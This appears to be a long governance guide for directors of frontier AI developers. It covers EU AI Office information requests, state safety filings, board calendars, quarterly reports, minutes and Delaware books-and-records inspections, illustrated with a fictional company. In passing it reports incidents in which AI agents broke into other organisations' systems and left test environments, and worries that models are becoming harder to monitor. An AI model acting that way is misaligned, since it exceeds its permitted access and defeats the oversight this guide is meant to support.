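The first requests went out within a month. Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which may be when the Commission announced them. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because his firm represents model providers in the EU. One set of questions covered safety and security, and another covered copyright and training data. On 1 September the Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*.

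The AI Office titled these letters "Simple request for information", and it is unclear whether the companies had to answer. Mondaq describes requests to model providers as legally binding and warns of fines for ignoring them. But it also explains that companies may decline the "simple" requests that the Act provides for certain AI systems. Counsel should check the legal basis cited in each letter rather than rely on its title. A misleading answer can lead to a fine in either case, so a voluntary reply needs the same checks as a compulsory one.

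The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that by 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that both had already supplied documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient. Her publication had not verified this. If it is correct, a board whose managers reported only that the company was "cooperating voluntarily" would have missed the most important fact, that the AI Office found the documents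 insufficient.

Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission sent more questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that replies arrived on 24 November and that the Commission had imposed no penalty.

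In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

#### Whether the AI Act covers tests

Some lawyers think the Act does not cover these incidents because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission can also point to Article 55, which requires providers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its use.

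A company could refuse to answer questions about a test on the ground that the Act does not apply. The committee should make that decision, because the company could be fined for refusing if the Commission's reading of the Act is right. In most cases the company would do better to answer accurately and state in the same letter that it does not accept that the Act applies.

### The correspondence log

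The general counsel should keep one log of dealings with every authority that asks about frontier AI safety, including attorneys general and governments outside the United States and the EU. Three entries from an imaginary developer's log might read:

| Authority and date | Subject | Deadline | Commitments made | Responsible officer | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's office, 11 January 2027 | Our request to file internal-use summaries twice a year | None | None | General counsel | Keep filing quarterly until the office agrees |
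| AI Office, 25 January | Questions about monitoring of internal agents | 15 February | On a call on 1 February, we promised test results with the answer | Head of safety | Committee chair reads the draft on 10 February |
| Illinois Agency, 2 February | Missing owner in our disclosure statement | 12 February | Corrected statement | General counsel | Filed on 4 February; obtain acknowledgement |

The log should also include phone calls and meetings, because officials may remember a promise that the company never wrote down. The AI Office entry records a call in which the company promised test results, which the head of safety now has to provide.

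Only officers named by the general counsel should make commitments to a regulator. The committee should approve any commitment that restricts a model or would last longer than a year. The Commission can make some commitments binding by decision, and it can reopen a closed case if the provider breaks them. A commitment can also affect how the board works. For example, a 2025 memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general lets the chair of OpenAI's safety committee observe another board's meetings.

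Some of the Commission's procedural rules also affect the log:

- The Commission treats a document as received on the day it sends an acknowledgement. It does not count an unreadable file or one with an invalid signature as received. The log should therefore record the acknowledgement as well as the date of sending.
- A company that needs more time must ask before the deadline and give reasons. The log should give an earlier date for deciding whether to ask.
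- The Commission can require a company to identify the business secrets in its documents and may treat anything left unmarked as open to disclosure. That deadline needs its own entry.

Each quarter, the committee should receive the log's open and overdue entries and a list of commitments still in force. Internal audit should also check the log against the places where letters arrive, including the mailboxes of the EU representative and the three contacts named in each state's disclosure statement. Letters can easily be missed, as when OpenAI's warning sat unread overnight in an Australian agency's public inbox.

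### When directors should read the original

A summary by management is enough for a reminder, an acknowledgement or a request for a missing form. The committee should receive the complete letter within two business days if an authority does any of the following:

- alleges a breach, or asks about facts that could amount to one;
- asks about an incident, or about a model at or above a risk threshold;
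- finds an earlier answer incomplete, late or inconsistent;
- uses, or threatens to use, a power to compel answers, test a model, restrict it or impose a fine;
- asks the company for a commitment that the committee would have to approve;
- asks what directors knew or did.

The committee's chair should receive the letter on the day it arrives if the company has less than a week to answer or if the authority proposes to stop or restrict a model. The full board should receive the original letters with the papers for its next meeting. Management can attach a one-page explanation, which some letters will need, but directors should be able to read the authority's own words without asking.

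The committee should receive a copy of every answer the company sends to a letter on this list, and the chair should read the draft if it denies a breach or corrects an earlier statement. Directors should not rewrite these drafts, but they can ask what evidence supports a statement and whether anyone inside the company disagrees with it.

A large developer may receive dozens of letters from regulators in a quarter, many with long annexes. The list above should leave out most of these letters. For the rest, directors can receive the letter itself and an index of the annexes, and request any annex they want to read.

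### Keeping accounts consistent

Different authorities may ask about the same event months apart, and different staff may answer them. Regulators can also learn about the event from sources other than the company. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in November that incident reports had not given Brussels an overall picture and that it had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also said that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower tool and a complaints channel for businesses that build on other companies' models.

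For each incident and each model in use, the company should keep one dated fact sheet with the figures, their source and the officer who confirmed them. Anyone drafting a filing should take the facts from this sheet. Before the filing goes out, someone who did not write it should compare it with what the company has already told other authorities and the public. From 2027, Illinois will require the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, which will make this comparison easier for outsiders.

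A company's accounts to different regulators can be consistent without being identical. For example, it might correctly report no critical safety incidents to California and one serious incident to the AI Office, because the definitions differ. The fact sheet should record the reason for any difference so the company can explain it immediately if an official asks.

### When an AI Office question contradicts a state filing

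Suppose a covered developer files an internal-use summary in all three states on 12 April 2027, stating that it "monitored all internal use of the model" in the first quarter. On 20 April the company sends the AI Office an updated Model Report, written by a different team, which says that 87% of internal sessions were monitored. On Monday 10 May the AI Office asks how the company controls the risk in the other 13%, and sets a deadline of 28 May for the reply.

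The AI Office has not seen the state filings, so it does not mention the contradiction in its letter. The general counsel finds it by searching earlier filings for statements about monitoring. The committee's chair receives the letter that day, and the general counsel orders staff to preserve the records. On Tuesday the committee receives the letter with the two statements side by side. In its covering note, management acknowledges that it has no explanation yet.

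By Thursday the safety team has the figures. The company ran about 200,000 sessions in the quarter and monitored 174,000 of them. The other 26,000 ran on a research cluster where nobody had installed the monitor. The person who wrote the state summary had asked only the team that runs the main platform.

The head of safety now has to find out whether anything went wrong in those 26,000 sessions, since an incident could start a filing deadline of 72 hours or less. If the safety framework promises monitoring of all internal use, the company has also broken that promise, and the line in the compliance register changes to "not met". The general counsel checks whether the company made the same claim in public.

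On Friday 14 May the company sends a corrected summary to all three states, with this note:

> In our summary of 12 April, we said we had monitored all internal use of the model in the first quarter. That was wrong. We monitored about 174,000 of 200,000 sessions. The others ran on a research cluster without a monitor. We found the error on 13 May while answering a question from another authority. We are checking the unmonitored sessions and will send the results by 11 June.

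The general counsel enters the promised date in the log as a commitment. The company might escape a penalty for the original statement, because the state laws excuse statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Asking only one team makes it harder to argue that the statement was reasonable. Leaving it uncorrected after 13 May would be even harder to defend.

Some managers may argue that "all internal use" meant use on the main platform. If the company had defined the term that way in earlier filings, a short explanation to each authority might be enough. But if the definition appeared only after the AI Office's question, the committee should treat the statement as an error.

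On 24 May, the chair reads the draft answer to the AI Office alongside the corrected summary. The answer gives the same figures as the summary, describes the repair and mentions the correction sent to the states. The AI Office did not ask about the state filings, but New York can share its summaries with other government bodies. If the AI Office learned of the correction from someone else, it might doubt the rest of the answer. The full board receives the letter, the answer and both versions of the summary at its next meeting.

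### Confidentiality and legal privilege

The public-records exemptions prevent state agencies from releasing a filing, but they do not stop a company from showing it to its directors, who have a duty to keep the company's information confidential. If an annex describes a serious weakness in a model, directors can read it on a secure device at the company's offices. The company may have to withhold part of the file from a director who also works for a competitor, and the committee should decide which part.

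EU proceedings put one real restriction on what directors can see. After the Commission issues preliminary findings, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see its complete file, because it may contain other companies' secrets. These advisers may not tell directors what the file contains. Directors can still read the findings and redacted copies of the documents cited in them, and outside counsel can advise them on how serious the case is.

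Legal privilege lets a company withhold from regulators and opponents in court its confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. A regulator's letter and the facts requested in it are not legal advice, so forwarding them through a lawyer does not make them privileged. The general counsel should send directors the letter and the facts in one document and the legal analysis in another. Under Delaware law, directors are generally entitled to see the company's privileged advice, and showing it to them does not ordinarily waive the privilege. The main exception is a director whose interests conflict with the company's, for instance because the regulator is investigating that director.

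Legal privilege may protect less in dealings with the Commission. The Commission's procedural regulation does not mention it, and in a 2010 competition case the EU's Court of Justice refused to protect communications with a company's in-house lawyers. If the same rule applies under the AI Act, the Commission might be able to obtain a general counsel's memorandum to the board. The company should therefore ask outside lawyers qualified in the EU to prepare the most sensitive analysis. Those lawyers may prefer to deliver it orally, but directors should still receive the authority's letter and the facts in writing.

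## The yearly calendar and the quarterly board report

Merrow AI is a fictional Delaware corporation that trains frontier models. It operates in California, New York, Illinois and the EU, meets the states' revenue test and has signed the Code of Practice. It has seven directors, three of whom form its safety committee. The board approved the current safety framework on 30 July 2026, and the company released its most capable model in the EU on 15 September 2026. Several of its 2027 deadlines run from those two dates.

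### The 2027 calendar

None of the four regimes specifies how often Merrow's board or committee must meet. The dates below are recommended, with board meetings every thirteen weeks and committee meetings every six or seven weeks.

| Date | Meeting | Fixed items |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January | Committee | Report on the fourth quarter of 2026; coverage memorandum, updated with 2026 revenue |
| 28 January | Board | Quarterly report; general counsel's yearly briefing on the law |
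| 4 March | Committee | Model Report due on 15 March; results of an incident drill |
| 22 April | Committee | Report on the first quarter; evidence for the main public safety claims |
| 29 April | Board | Quarterly report; staff survey on the disclosure channel |
| 10 June | Committee | Draft changes to the framework; older models' readiness for the EU's August deadline |
| 22 July | Committee | Report on the second quarter; recommendation on the framework |
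| 29 July | Board | Quarterly report; vote on the framework |
| 9 September | Committee | Model Report due on 15 September; choice of the Illinois auditor |
| 21 October | Committee | Report on the third quarter; results of a practice audit |
| 28 October | Board | Quarterly report; staff, money and computing power for safety in 2028 |
| 9 December | Committee | Review of its charter; readiness for the 2028 Illinois duties |

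Each board meeting falls about four weeks after the quarter ends. That gives managers two weeks to write the report and the committee a week to read it before it meets.

Starting in 2027, the general counsel's January briefing will also cover whether California's Department of Technology recommends changing the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires the department to make a recommendation by 1 January each year. A change could alter which companies the law covers.

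Merrow has less freedom over the next set of dates because the intervals come from SB 53, the New York State Senate's amendment, the Illinois General Assembly's Act and the Code, as set out in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| Task | Required interval | Set by | Merrow's dates in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-use summary | Every three months, or another permitted schedule | Law in all three states | 12 January, 12 April, 12 July, 12 October |
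| Sharing employee disclosures with officers and directors | At least once each quarter | Law in California and Illinois | 22 January, 23 April, 23 July, 22 October |
| Update to an employee who made a disclosure | Monthly | Law in California and Illinois | Depends on the disclosure |
| Written notice of employees' rights | Yearly, unless the company posts the notice at work | Law in California and Illinois | 4 January |
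| Framework review | At least once a year | Law in California and New York; Illinois from 2028 | 29 July |
| Framework assessment | Every 12 months from a model's release, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework | Code | Finished by 29 July; due by 15 September |
| Updated Model Report on the most capable models | At least every six months, with exceptions | Code | 15 March, 15 September |
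| Disclosure statement | Yearly in Illinois, every two years in New York, sooner if the facts change | Law | Illinois by 15 December, a year after the first filing |

Merrow also still sells one model released before 2 August 2025. According to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act site, that model must comply with the AI Act by 2 August 2027. The committee checks the model in June, while there is time to fix or withdraw it.

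The state laws don't say whether "once per year" means every calendar year or every twelve months, but the 29 July vote satisfies both readings. The AI Office must receive any revised text by 5 August. Merrow should publish the revision on the same day, although the states would allow it to wait until 28 August, and nobody should rely on the revision before it is published.

The employee disclosures should go out on their fixed dates even if a board meeting is postponed. If the April meeting were moved to July, Merrow would still have to share disclosures during the second quarter.

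### What Illinois adds in 2028

The Illinois Act's framework and audit duties start a year after its other provisions. Levi and colleagues see the delay as time for developers to decide how to fit Illinois into their compliance programmes for California and New York.

The framework duty adds little to Merrow's calendar, because the company already reviews its framework every July. The audit needs its own dates:

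| 2028 | Step | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| January | Merrow signs the audit contract | Law requires the company to hire an auditor every year; the month is a choice |
| February to September | The auditor tests controls and interviews staff | Choice |
| 10 October | The auditor delivers the full report | Choice, written into the contract |
| 19 October | The committee questions the auditor and reviews redactions | Choice |
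| 26 October | The board discusses the full report | Choice |
| 9 November | Last day to publish the summary and redacted report and send the redacted report to the state | Law: 30 days after receipt |

If the auditor delivers the report in October, the committee and the board can discuss it at regular meetings before Merrow publishes it. An April report would reach directors sooner, but the auditor could test only three months of compliance with the Illinois framework duty.

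### How often other organisations report

Guidance for directors often doesn't specify how frequently they should receive reports. Stanford Law School recommends one governance pack that managers update "at a cadence the board sets". ASIC's *Director and officer oversight of non-financial risk report* (2019), from Australia's companies regulator, calls on board committees to give the full board timely updates on material risks. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes its safety committee's minutes, so their practice can't be compared with this guidance.

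The 2026 Boeing ruling allows a closer comparison.

| Subject | Boeing | EU Code | Merrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety report to the full board | Every meeting for commercial aircraft; twice a year for the whole company | Left to the company | Every quarter |
| Committee meetings | About every six weeks | Left to the company | Every six or seven weeks |
| Wider compliance review | Yearly | Every 12 months, or sooner for cause | Yearly |
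| Serious incident | Directors told within 24 hours or as soon as practicable | AI Office told within 2 to 15 days | Chair told at once; committee within a day |

Boeing's interval comes to almost nine committee meetings a year, about the same number Merrow would hold with its eight regular meetings and a few special ones. No court has held that a board must meet this often.

The comparison is weak in one respect, because an aircraft design can stay in production for decades, while a developer may replace its main model within months. Merrow therefore relies more than Boeing does on reports prompted by particular events.

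### Meetings between the regular dates

Suppose Merrow gives a model access to new tools on 1 January. The change appears in the first-quarter report, which the board discusses on 29 April, almost 17 weeks later. Monthly board meetings would shorten the wait, but directors could still learn of a release after it had happened.

The Code deals with a similar problem in testing. Signatories run lighter evaluations at set trigger points, which can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, or who can use the model and what it can do. Directors can use triggers in the same way:

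| Event | What directors receive | Meeting |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a new risk threshold | Release paper, including plans for internal use | Committee, before release or extensive internal use |
| The committee delays a model, or disagrees with the chief executive about one | Both positions in writing | Board, within five days |
| A release depends on a change to the framework | Old and new text side by side | Board, at least two weeks before the release |
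| A change to a released model could undermine the case for its safety | Updated risk assessment | Committee, before the change reaches customers |
| A serious incident or near miss occurs at Merrow, or with a similar model elsewhere | What happened, and whether Merrow has the same weakness | Committee, within two days for Merrow's own incident and a week for another company's |
| An authority proposes to restrict a model or issues preliminary findings | The original letter | Committee, within a week |

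The meeting deadlines are recommendations based partly on requirements in the Code. A signatory must confirm its framework at least two weeks before it places a model on the market. If it deliberately changes a model already on the market, it must finish a full risk assessment and update the Model Report before customers receive the change. Using more computing power to run a model can be enough to require an update if it materially changes what the model can do.

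The Code also lists near misses with similar models as a possible ground for reassessing a framework early. A break-in by a competitor's AI agents could therefore lead Merrow to add a meeting to its calendar.

Directors can plan for some of these meetings. For risks with defined tiers, the Code requires a company's framework to include an estimate of when the company will have a model above the highest tier its models have already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates. If the April report says that Merrow's next model, M-6, may reach the cyber threshold in May or June, directors can reserve 25 May for a special meeting.

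Suppose M-6 reaches the threshold on 11 May and Merrow wants to release it on 3 June. The head of safety tells the committee's chair on 11 May and sends the release paper on 18 May. The committee meets on 25 May, nine days before the planned release, because its next regular meeting is on 10 June, a week after the release date.

A developer may change its models every week. Most changes do not need a meeting, and the head of safety can list them in the quarterly report. But small changes can add up to a large one, so the developer should compare each new version with the one the committee last reviewed. A new version will nearly always differ little from last week's.

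If Merrow needs more than one special committee meeting a quarter for two quarters in a row, it should schedule monthly meetings. Directors who know the dates in advance can prepare properly.

Every director may want to attend an urgent committee meeting. The consultancy Rhizome's summary, *Key messages from the first report of ASIC's corporate governance task force*, describes boards where all the directors attended risk committee meetings, including those who were not members. ASIC thought everyone who attended should be a member, partly because non-members have no right to make decisions. If all seven of Merrow's directors want to discuss a release, the chair should call a board meeting, where all of them can vote.

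### The quarterly report, item by item

The committee and the full board should receive the same report, so managers do not have to keep two versions consistent. The committee adds one page for the board on what it decided and what it still doubts. The report itself has nine items and a limit of 12 pages.

| Item | Owner | Pages | Standard question from directors | Response required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
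| 1. Summary and open actions | General counsel | 1 | What has become worse since the last report? | Confirm the list of open actions |
| 2. Framework compliance | Head of safety | 2 | Which promise are we least sure we are keeping? | Decide on the remedy for each serious exception |
| 3. Models and thresholds | Head of safety | 2 | Which model could reach a threshold before we next meet? | Reserve dates for special meetings |
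| 4. Incidents | General counsel | 2 | Which decision not to file was the closest? | Choose log entries to read in full |
| 5. Employee disclosures | General counsel | 1 | Which allegation does management dispute, and why? | Each director acknowledges receipt |
| 6. Regulators | General counsel | 1 | What have we promised, and by when? | Approve commitments reserved for the committee |
| 7. Audit | Head of internal audit | 1 | Which result did management report as better than you found it? | Accept or refuse new completion dates |
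| 8. Public statements | General counsel | 1 | Is anything we say in public no longer true? | Acknowledge corrections |
| 9. Resources | Chief executive | 1 | What did the safety team ask for and not receive? | Approve more, or record why not |

The text of employee disclosures and important letters from regulators go in annexes outside the page limit, because the limit doesn't justify withholding material that a statute requires the company to share.

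Acknowledging an item means only that a director has received and read it. If an item describes a continuing breach of the law or the framework, directors need to decide what to do about it, for instance by setting a deadline for fixing it or restricting the model. If they only note the breach each quarter, they allow it to continue. ASIC found that management at large Australian financial companies "all too often" operated outside the limits on non-financial risk that boards had approved.

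### A completed first page

The first page of Merrow's report for the board meeting on 29 April might read as follows. The counts run to 31 March, and the last column is current to 23 April, when the papers go out.

| Subject | Fourth quarter | First quarter | What directors need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework promises | 40 of 45 tested; 2 exceptions | 42 of 45 tested; 3 exceptions | Serious: a research cluster ran a model above the cyber threshold without the required monitor. Staff closed the cluster on 9 March, the day they found out |
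| Models | 1 release | No releases | M-6 may reach the cyber threshold in May or June |
| Possible incidents | 3 reviewed; none filed | 5 reviewed; 1 filed | All three states have the report. The head of security disagreed with one decision not to file |
| Employee disclosures | 2 received; none open beyond 60 days | 4 received; 1 open beyond 60 days | That case will be 103 days old at the meeting. Outside counsel is waiting for two interviews and expects to finish by 14 May |
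| Regulators | 1 open question | 2 open questions | The AI Office expects an answer about internal monitoring by 14 May |
| Audit recommendations | 6 open; none overdue | 8 open; 2 overdue | Both overdue items concern access to model weights |
| Public statements | No corrections | 1 correction | The website wrongly said that Merrow monitored all internal use |
| Computing power for safety | All that the team requested | 75% of the request | Two tests of M-6 will start two weeks late |
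| Actions directors requested | 7 open | 5 added; 4 closed; 8 open | One is a month late: the plan for replacing the head of security |

Below the table, the page asks for two decisions:

> 1. May the research cluster reopen on 17 May if internal audit confirms that its monitor works?
> 2. Should Merrow delay another project to give the M-6 tests their full computing power?

The first row shows why directors need counts as well as percentages. Merrow kept 39 of the 42 promises it tested, or 93%. But it has 45 promises, so it can show that it kept only 87% of them. A director should ask which three it did not test, and whether those three also went untested last quarter.

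A figure in the disclosure row can go out of date before the board meets. The oldest case had been open for 74 days on 31 March and will have passed 90 days by the meeting. Managers must explain the delay once a case reaches 90 days, so the last column has to give the later figure.

### Common faults in board papers

*ASIC urges companies to better manage non-financial risk* (Australian Institute of Company Directors, 2019) says the regulator based its findings on almost 30,000 documents from seven large financial companies and interviews with 60 directors and senior executives. Those companies worked under different laws and sold very different products from an AI developer's, but their directors also had to find serious risks in long papers.

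Excessive length is the easiest fault to recognise in a board paper. According to Rhizome, ASIC warned that long board packs could bury information about non-financial risk. A page limit helps only if managers remove something when they add something. ASIC also advised risk committees to focus on outcomes more than processes, which suggests cutting details about process first. Merrow's directors don't need a paragraph about how many staff attended safety training if the report already shows whether those staff followed the procedure.

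A single coloured rating shortens a report but can hide its most important fact. If Merrow marked any result above 90% green, its 93% for framework promises would be green in a quarter when a model above a risk threshold ran without its monitor. The other two exceptions were minor, since staff reviewed a batch of alerts a few hours late and an outside evaluator had four days with a model instead of five, but all three count equally in the percentage. Colours can help directors find the exceptions, as long as each serious exception has its own line and is never marked green because of an average.

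When papers arrive late, directors must either decide without reading them or delay the decision. Merrow sends papers seven days before a committee meeting and six days before a board meeting. If a release paper arrives the night before, the committee should postpone its decision, which also delays the release. After one or two postponements, managers are likely to meet the deadline. The deadline does not apply to news of an incident.

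Reports can also contain only favourable news without anyone lying. A manager might report the number of jailbreaks found in January, the average response time in April and the results of a staff survey in July, choosing whichever looks best each time. The committee should fix the measures for a year and approve any change before managers know the next result. Each owner should also name the worst result in their area, and internal audit should add one subject that management did not choose.

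The last common fault is that items disappear from the report before anyone resolves them. A manager promises a repair in January, the April report has a new format, and nobody mentions the repair again. Merrow gives every item a permanent number and checks the total each quarter. It began the first quarter with seven open actions, added five and closed four, so eight should remain. If the next report begins with six, someone has removed two without explanation. Only the committee can close an action that directors requested, and it should first see evidence that the repair works.

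Items can also be lost when they are raised in private. ASIC's report says that boards should not lose material information in undocumented closed sessions, and that informal meetings should not leave some directors knowing more than others. When the head of safety meets Merrow's committee without other executives, the chair should write down any serious concern and add it to the list of open actions. If the wording would expose the person who raised the concern, the list can instead show just a number and the date by which the committee must return to the matter.

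## Minutes, inspection rights and a test against a hypothetical complaint

A stockholder who suspects that directors ignored a safety problem will usually try to read the board's minutes before suing. Merrow AI's quarterly report, and the minutes of the meeting where the directors discussed it, could therefore become the main evidence of what they did.

### How stockholders obtain records

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets stockholders inspect certain company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. This "books-and-records inspection" helps stockholders because a derivative complaint must plead specific facts about the board, and they normally cannot compel the defendants to hand over evidence until the complaint survives a motion to dismiss.

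The stockholder sends the company a written demand under oath that describes the purpose and the records wanted. If the company refuses, or does not reply within five business days, the stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order an inspection. A stockholder investigating wrongdoing needs only a "credible basis" to suspect it, which means some evidence that it may have happened.

After a public AI incident, many stockholders could meet that test. A&O Shearman's *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules* (2026) reports that in a case about Paramount, the Delaware Supreme Court accepted "sufficiently reliable hearsay" in support of a demand. A careful press report that managers had overruled safety staff might therefore be enough. The court also allowed evidence that emerged after the demand, but only in exceptional circumstances. It split three to two (Rosenello and Brown,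 *Hindsight Is 20/20?*, 2026).

Courts are stricter about procedure. According to McCarter & English's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Strict Enforcement of Section 220 Procedural Requirements*, a stockholder can lose the right to inspect by failing to swear to the final version of the demand or by suing before the five days are up. Ekiner's *Parallel Plenary and Section 220 Actions Defeat Stockholder Plaintiff's Proper Purpose* describes a stockholder who sued over a merger, dropped the case and then demanded records about the same matters. A magistrate found that he had no proper purpose, and the Delaware Supreme Court rejected his final appeal in *O'Neill v. Summit Materials, Inc* (2026). Stockholders therefore have good reason to inspect records before suing.

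### What SB 21 changed

Delaware courts once limited inspection to formal documents. Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025) recounts how they gradually extended it to emails and text messages, some of them many years old. The legislature reversed much of that expansion in March 2025 with SB 21, which defines "books and records" as a closed list. The new rules apply to demands made after 17 February 2025.

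| Records on the list | Period covered | Use in an oversight case |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of board and committee meetings, and records of their actions | No limit in the statute | Show what directors discussed and decided |
| Papers given to the board or a committee "in connection with actions taken" | No limit in the statute | Show what directors knew |
| Minutes of stockholder meetings, communications to all stockholders, and annual accounts | Three years before the demand | Show what the company told investors |
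| Directors' and officers' independence questionnaires | No limit in the statute | Help show whether directors could judge a lawsuit impartially |
| Charter, current bylaws and certain agreements with stockholders | No limit in the statute | Show who holds which powers |

The three-year limit does not cover board minutes or board papers, although a court may still choose that period. Wright (2025), in *Moran v. Unation, Inc*, called these records "unbounded by time" but ordered only three years of them. Wright is a magistrate in the Court of Chancery, whose judges can review the decision. Directors should expect an inspection to cover about three years, and longer if the alleged problem began earlier.

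The words "in connection with actions taken" are also unclear. If directors merely note a quarterly safety report, a company could argue that they took no action and that the report is not on the list, although their minutes would still be. A company should not design its reports around this argument, because the report may be the directors' best evidence that they were paying attention, and the company can always choose to produce it even if a court could not order it to.

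A company that produces records can require the stockholder to treat everything in them as part of any later complaint. According to Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records?* (2025), SB 21 wrote this practice into the statute along with the right to redact irrelevant information. If a complaint quotes one alarming sentence from a report, the judge can then also read the next page, which describes how the problem was fixed.

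Stockholders of a parent company can sometimes also inspect a subsidiary's records, if the parent holds them or could obtain them through its control of the subsidiary. The parent's stockholders may therefore be able to inspect the safety committee minutes of a subsidiary AI laboratory.

#### When formal records do not exist

If a company has no board or committee minutes, the court can order it to produce their "functional equivalent". Wright interprets this as documents that contain substantially the same information and would lead a reasonable reader to substantially the same conclusions. If a developer's directors settle safety questions in a group chat and never write minutes, the chat could qualify. The court can order only what is "necessary and essential" to the stockholder's purpose.

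The statute's one other route to records outside the list requires the stockholder to show a compelling need for specific records and prove by clear and convincing evidence that they are necessary and essential. Wright held that a need is compelling if the records are pivotal to the stockholder's purpose and the information is not available elsewhere. He granted an order on this basis in *Moran*, but the company had not defended the case, so he accepted the stockholder's allegations as true.

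The Delaware Court of Chancery's decision in *City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc.* (2026) is a better guide because both sides took part. Dayforce, a payroll software company, had agreed to a $12.3 billion takeover. It told stockholders about discussions at three board meetings, but the minutes of those meetings left the discussions out. The directors had held part of each meeting privately, in executive session, without keeping separate minutes of that session.

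The magistrate decided that the gaps helped to justify an investigation but did not entitle the stockholders to directors' emails and notes, because the stockholders had not proved that such records existed and were essential. She did order Dayforce to produce financial forecasts that the board had reviewed at four meetings. Renck (2026) observes in *Another "Minute About Minutes"* that under older decisions the gaps might have entitled the stockholders to the emails too.

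#### What a court may infer from silence

SB 21 makes it harder for stockholders to get other records when minutes are thin, but thin minutes can still hurt directors. In the first Boeing case, Zurn inferred that information helpful to the directors did not exist if it was missing from the company's production. When Unation refused to show core records to its own chief executive, Wright thought the most likely explanation was that some or all of them did not exist.

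Minutes and board papers remain open to inspection, and they are where one would expect to find the board's own oversight. Directors might now argue that the absence of a safety discussion proves less than it did in 2021, because the stockholder saw only a narrow set of records. That argument is fair for emails but weak for minutes and board papers.

Good board papers can also help directors when other evidence is unclear. Renck describes a second ruling from August 2026, *NCP v. Odfjell*, in which directors gave conflicting testimony about whether they had discussed a subject. The agenda listed the subject, the presentation had a slide on it, and the meeting had lasted two days. The judge concluded that the discussion had probably taken place.

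### What useful minutes record

Minutes do not need to reproduce a conversation. For each serious safety subject, they should record:

1. the papers directors received, and when;
2. the main questions they asked and the answers;
3. what they decided, including a decision to do nothing, and why;
4. who has to do what by when;
5. at a later meeting, whether that person did it and how directors know.

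The minutes can leave out the names of directors who asked questions, but a director who dissents should be able to have the dissent recorded. Renck advises companies to give each subject space in the minutes in proportion to its importance, because judges notice how long a discussion appears to have lasted.

Merrow's board met on 29 April 2027 to consider, among other things, the research cluster that had run a powerful model without its required monitor. A weak entry might read:

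> The head of safety updated the Board on safety matters, including the research cluster. Discussion followed. The Board expressed confidence in management.

A strong entry for the same discussion might read:

> Directors received the first-quarter report on 23 April and discussed framework compliance for 35 minutes. The head of safety explained that a research cluster had run a model above the cyber threshold for 19 days without the required monitor. Staff closed the cluster on 9 March, the day they found out. Directors asked whether the model had tried to reach outside systems and why nobody had noticed sooner. The head of safety said network records showed no such attempt. The cluster had been missing from the list of systems that staff check each week, and they have now added it. The general counsel gave legal advice about the cluster. The Board decided to keep the cluster closed until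 at least 17 May, and until internal audit confirmed in writing that its monitor worked. The head of internal audit will report to the committee's chair by 14 May (Action 31).

The first entry doesn't show what directors had read, what worried them or whether the cluster was still running. Its last sentence seems designed to reassure an outsider. The second entry is more useful to a stockholder's lawyer because it establishes that all the directors present knew about a departure from the framework. It also shows what they did about it.

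The strong entry still needs an ending, which appears in the committee's minutes of 10 June:

> Action 31. In internal audit's test on 13 May, the monitor missed 2 of 40 sessions, so the cluster stayed closed. After repairs, the monitor caught all 40 sessions in a second test on 27 May. The cluster reopened on 28 May. The Committee read both test reports and closed the action.

Without the June entry, the minutes would show that directors knew about the problem in April, gave an order and never asked whether anyone had carried it out. A plaintiff would compare the minutes of successive meetings to look for this kind of gap. Longer minutes and better questions in April would only make it clearer that directors had understood the danger.

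The secretary should circulate draft minutes within a few days, while directors remember the meeting, and the board or committee should approve them at its next meeting. Private sessions also need a short entry listing the subjects discussed and any action taken. If an incident happens before directors approve the minutes, the secretary should keep the existing draft and have outside counsel review any changes, because adding a question that nobody asked would be far more damaging than a thin entry.

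### Separating legal advice from the record

Legal privilege protects what a lawyer advised, but ordinarily not the fact that directors took advice, its general subject, or the events they asked about. Merrow's minutes therefore record that the general counsel advised on the research cluster, and the advice itself is in a separate confidential memorandum.

The secretary could instead have written, "The general counsel said we probably broke our framework and could face a penalty, so the Board kept the cluster closed." The company would then want to redact most of that sentence before a stockholder saw it, and might redact the directors' decision along with the legal advice. Recording the decision and its practical reasons in a separate paragraph avoids this problem.

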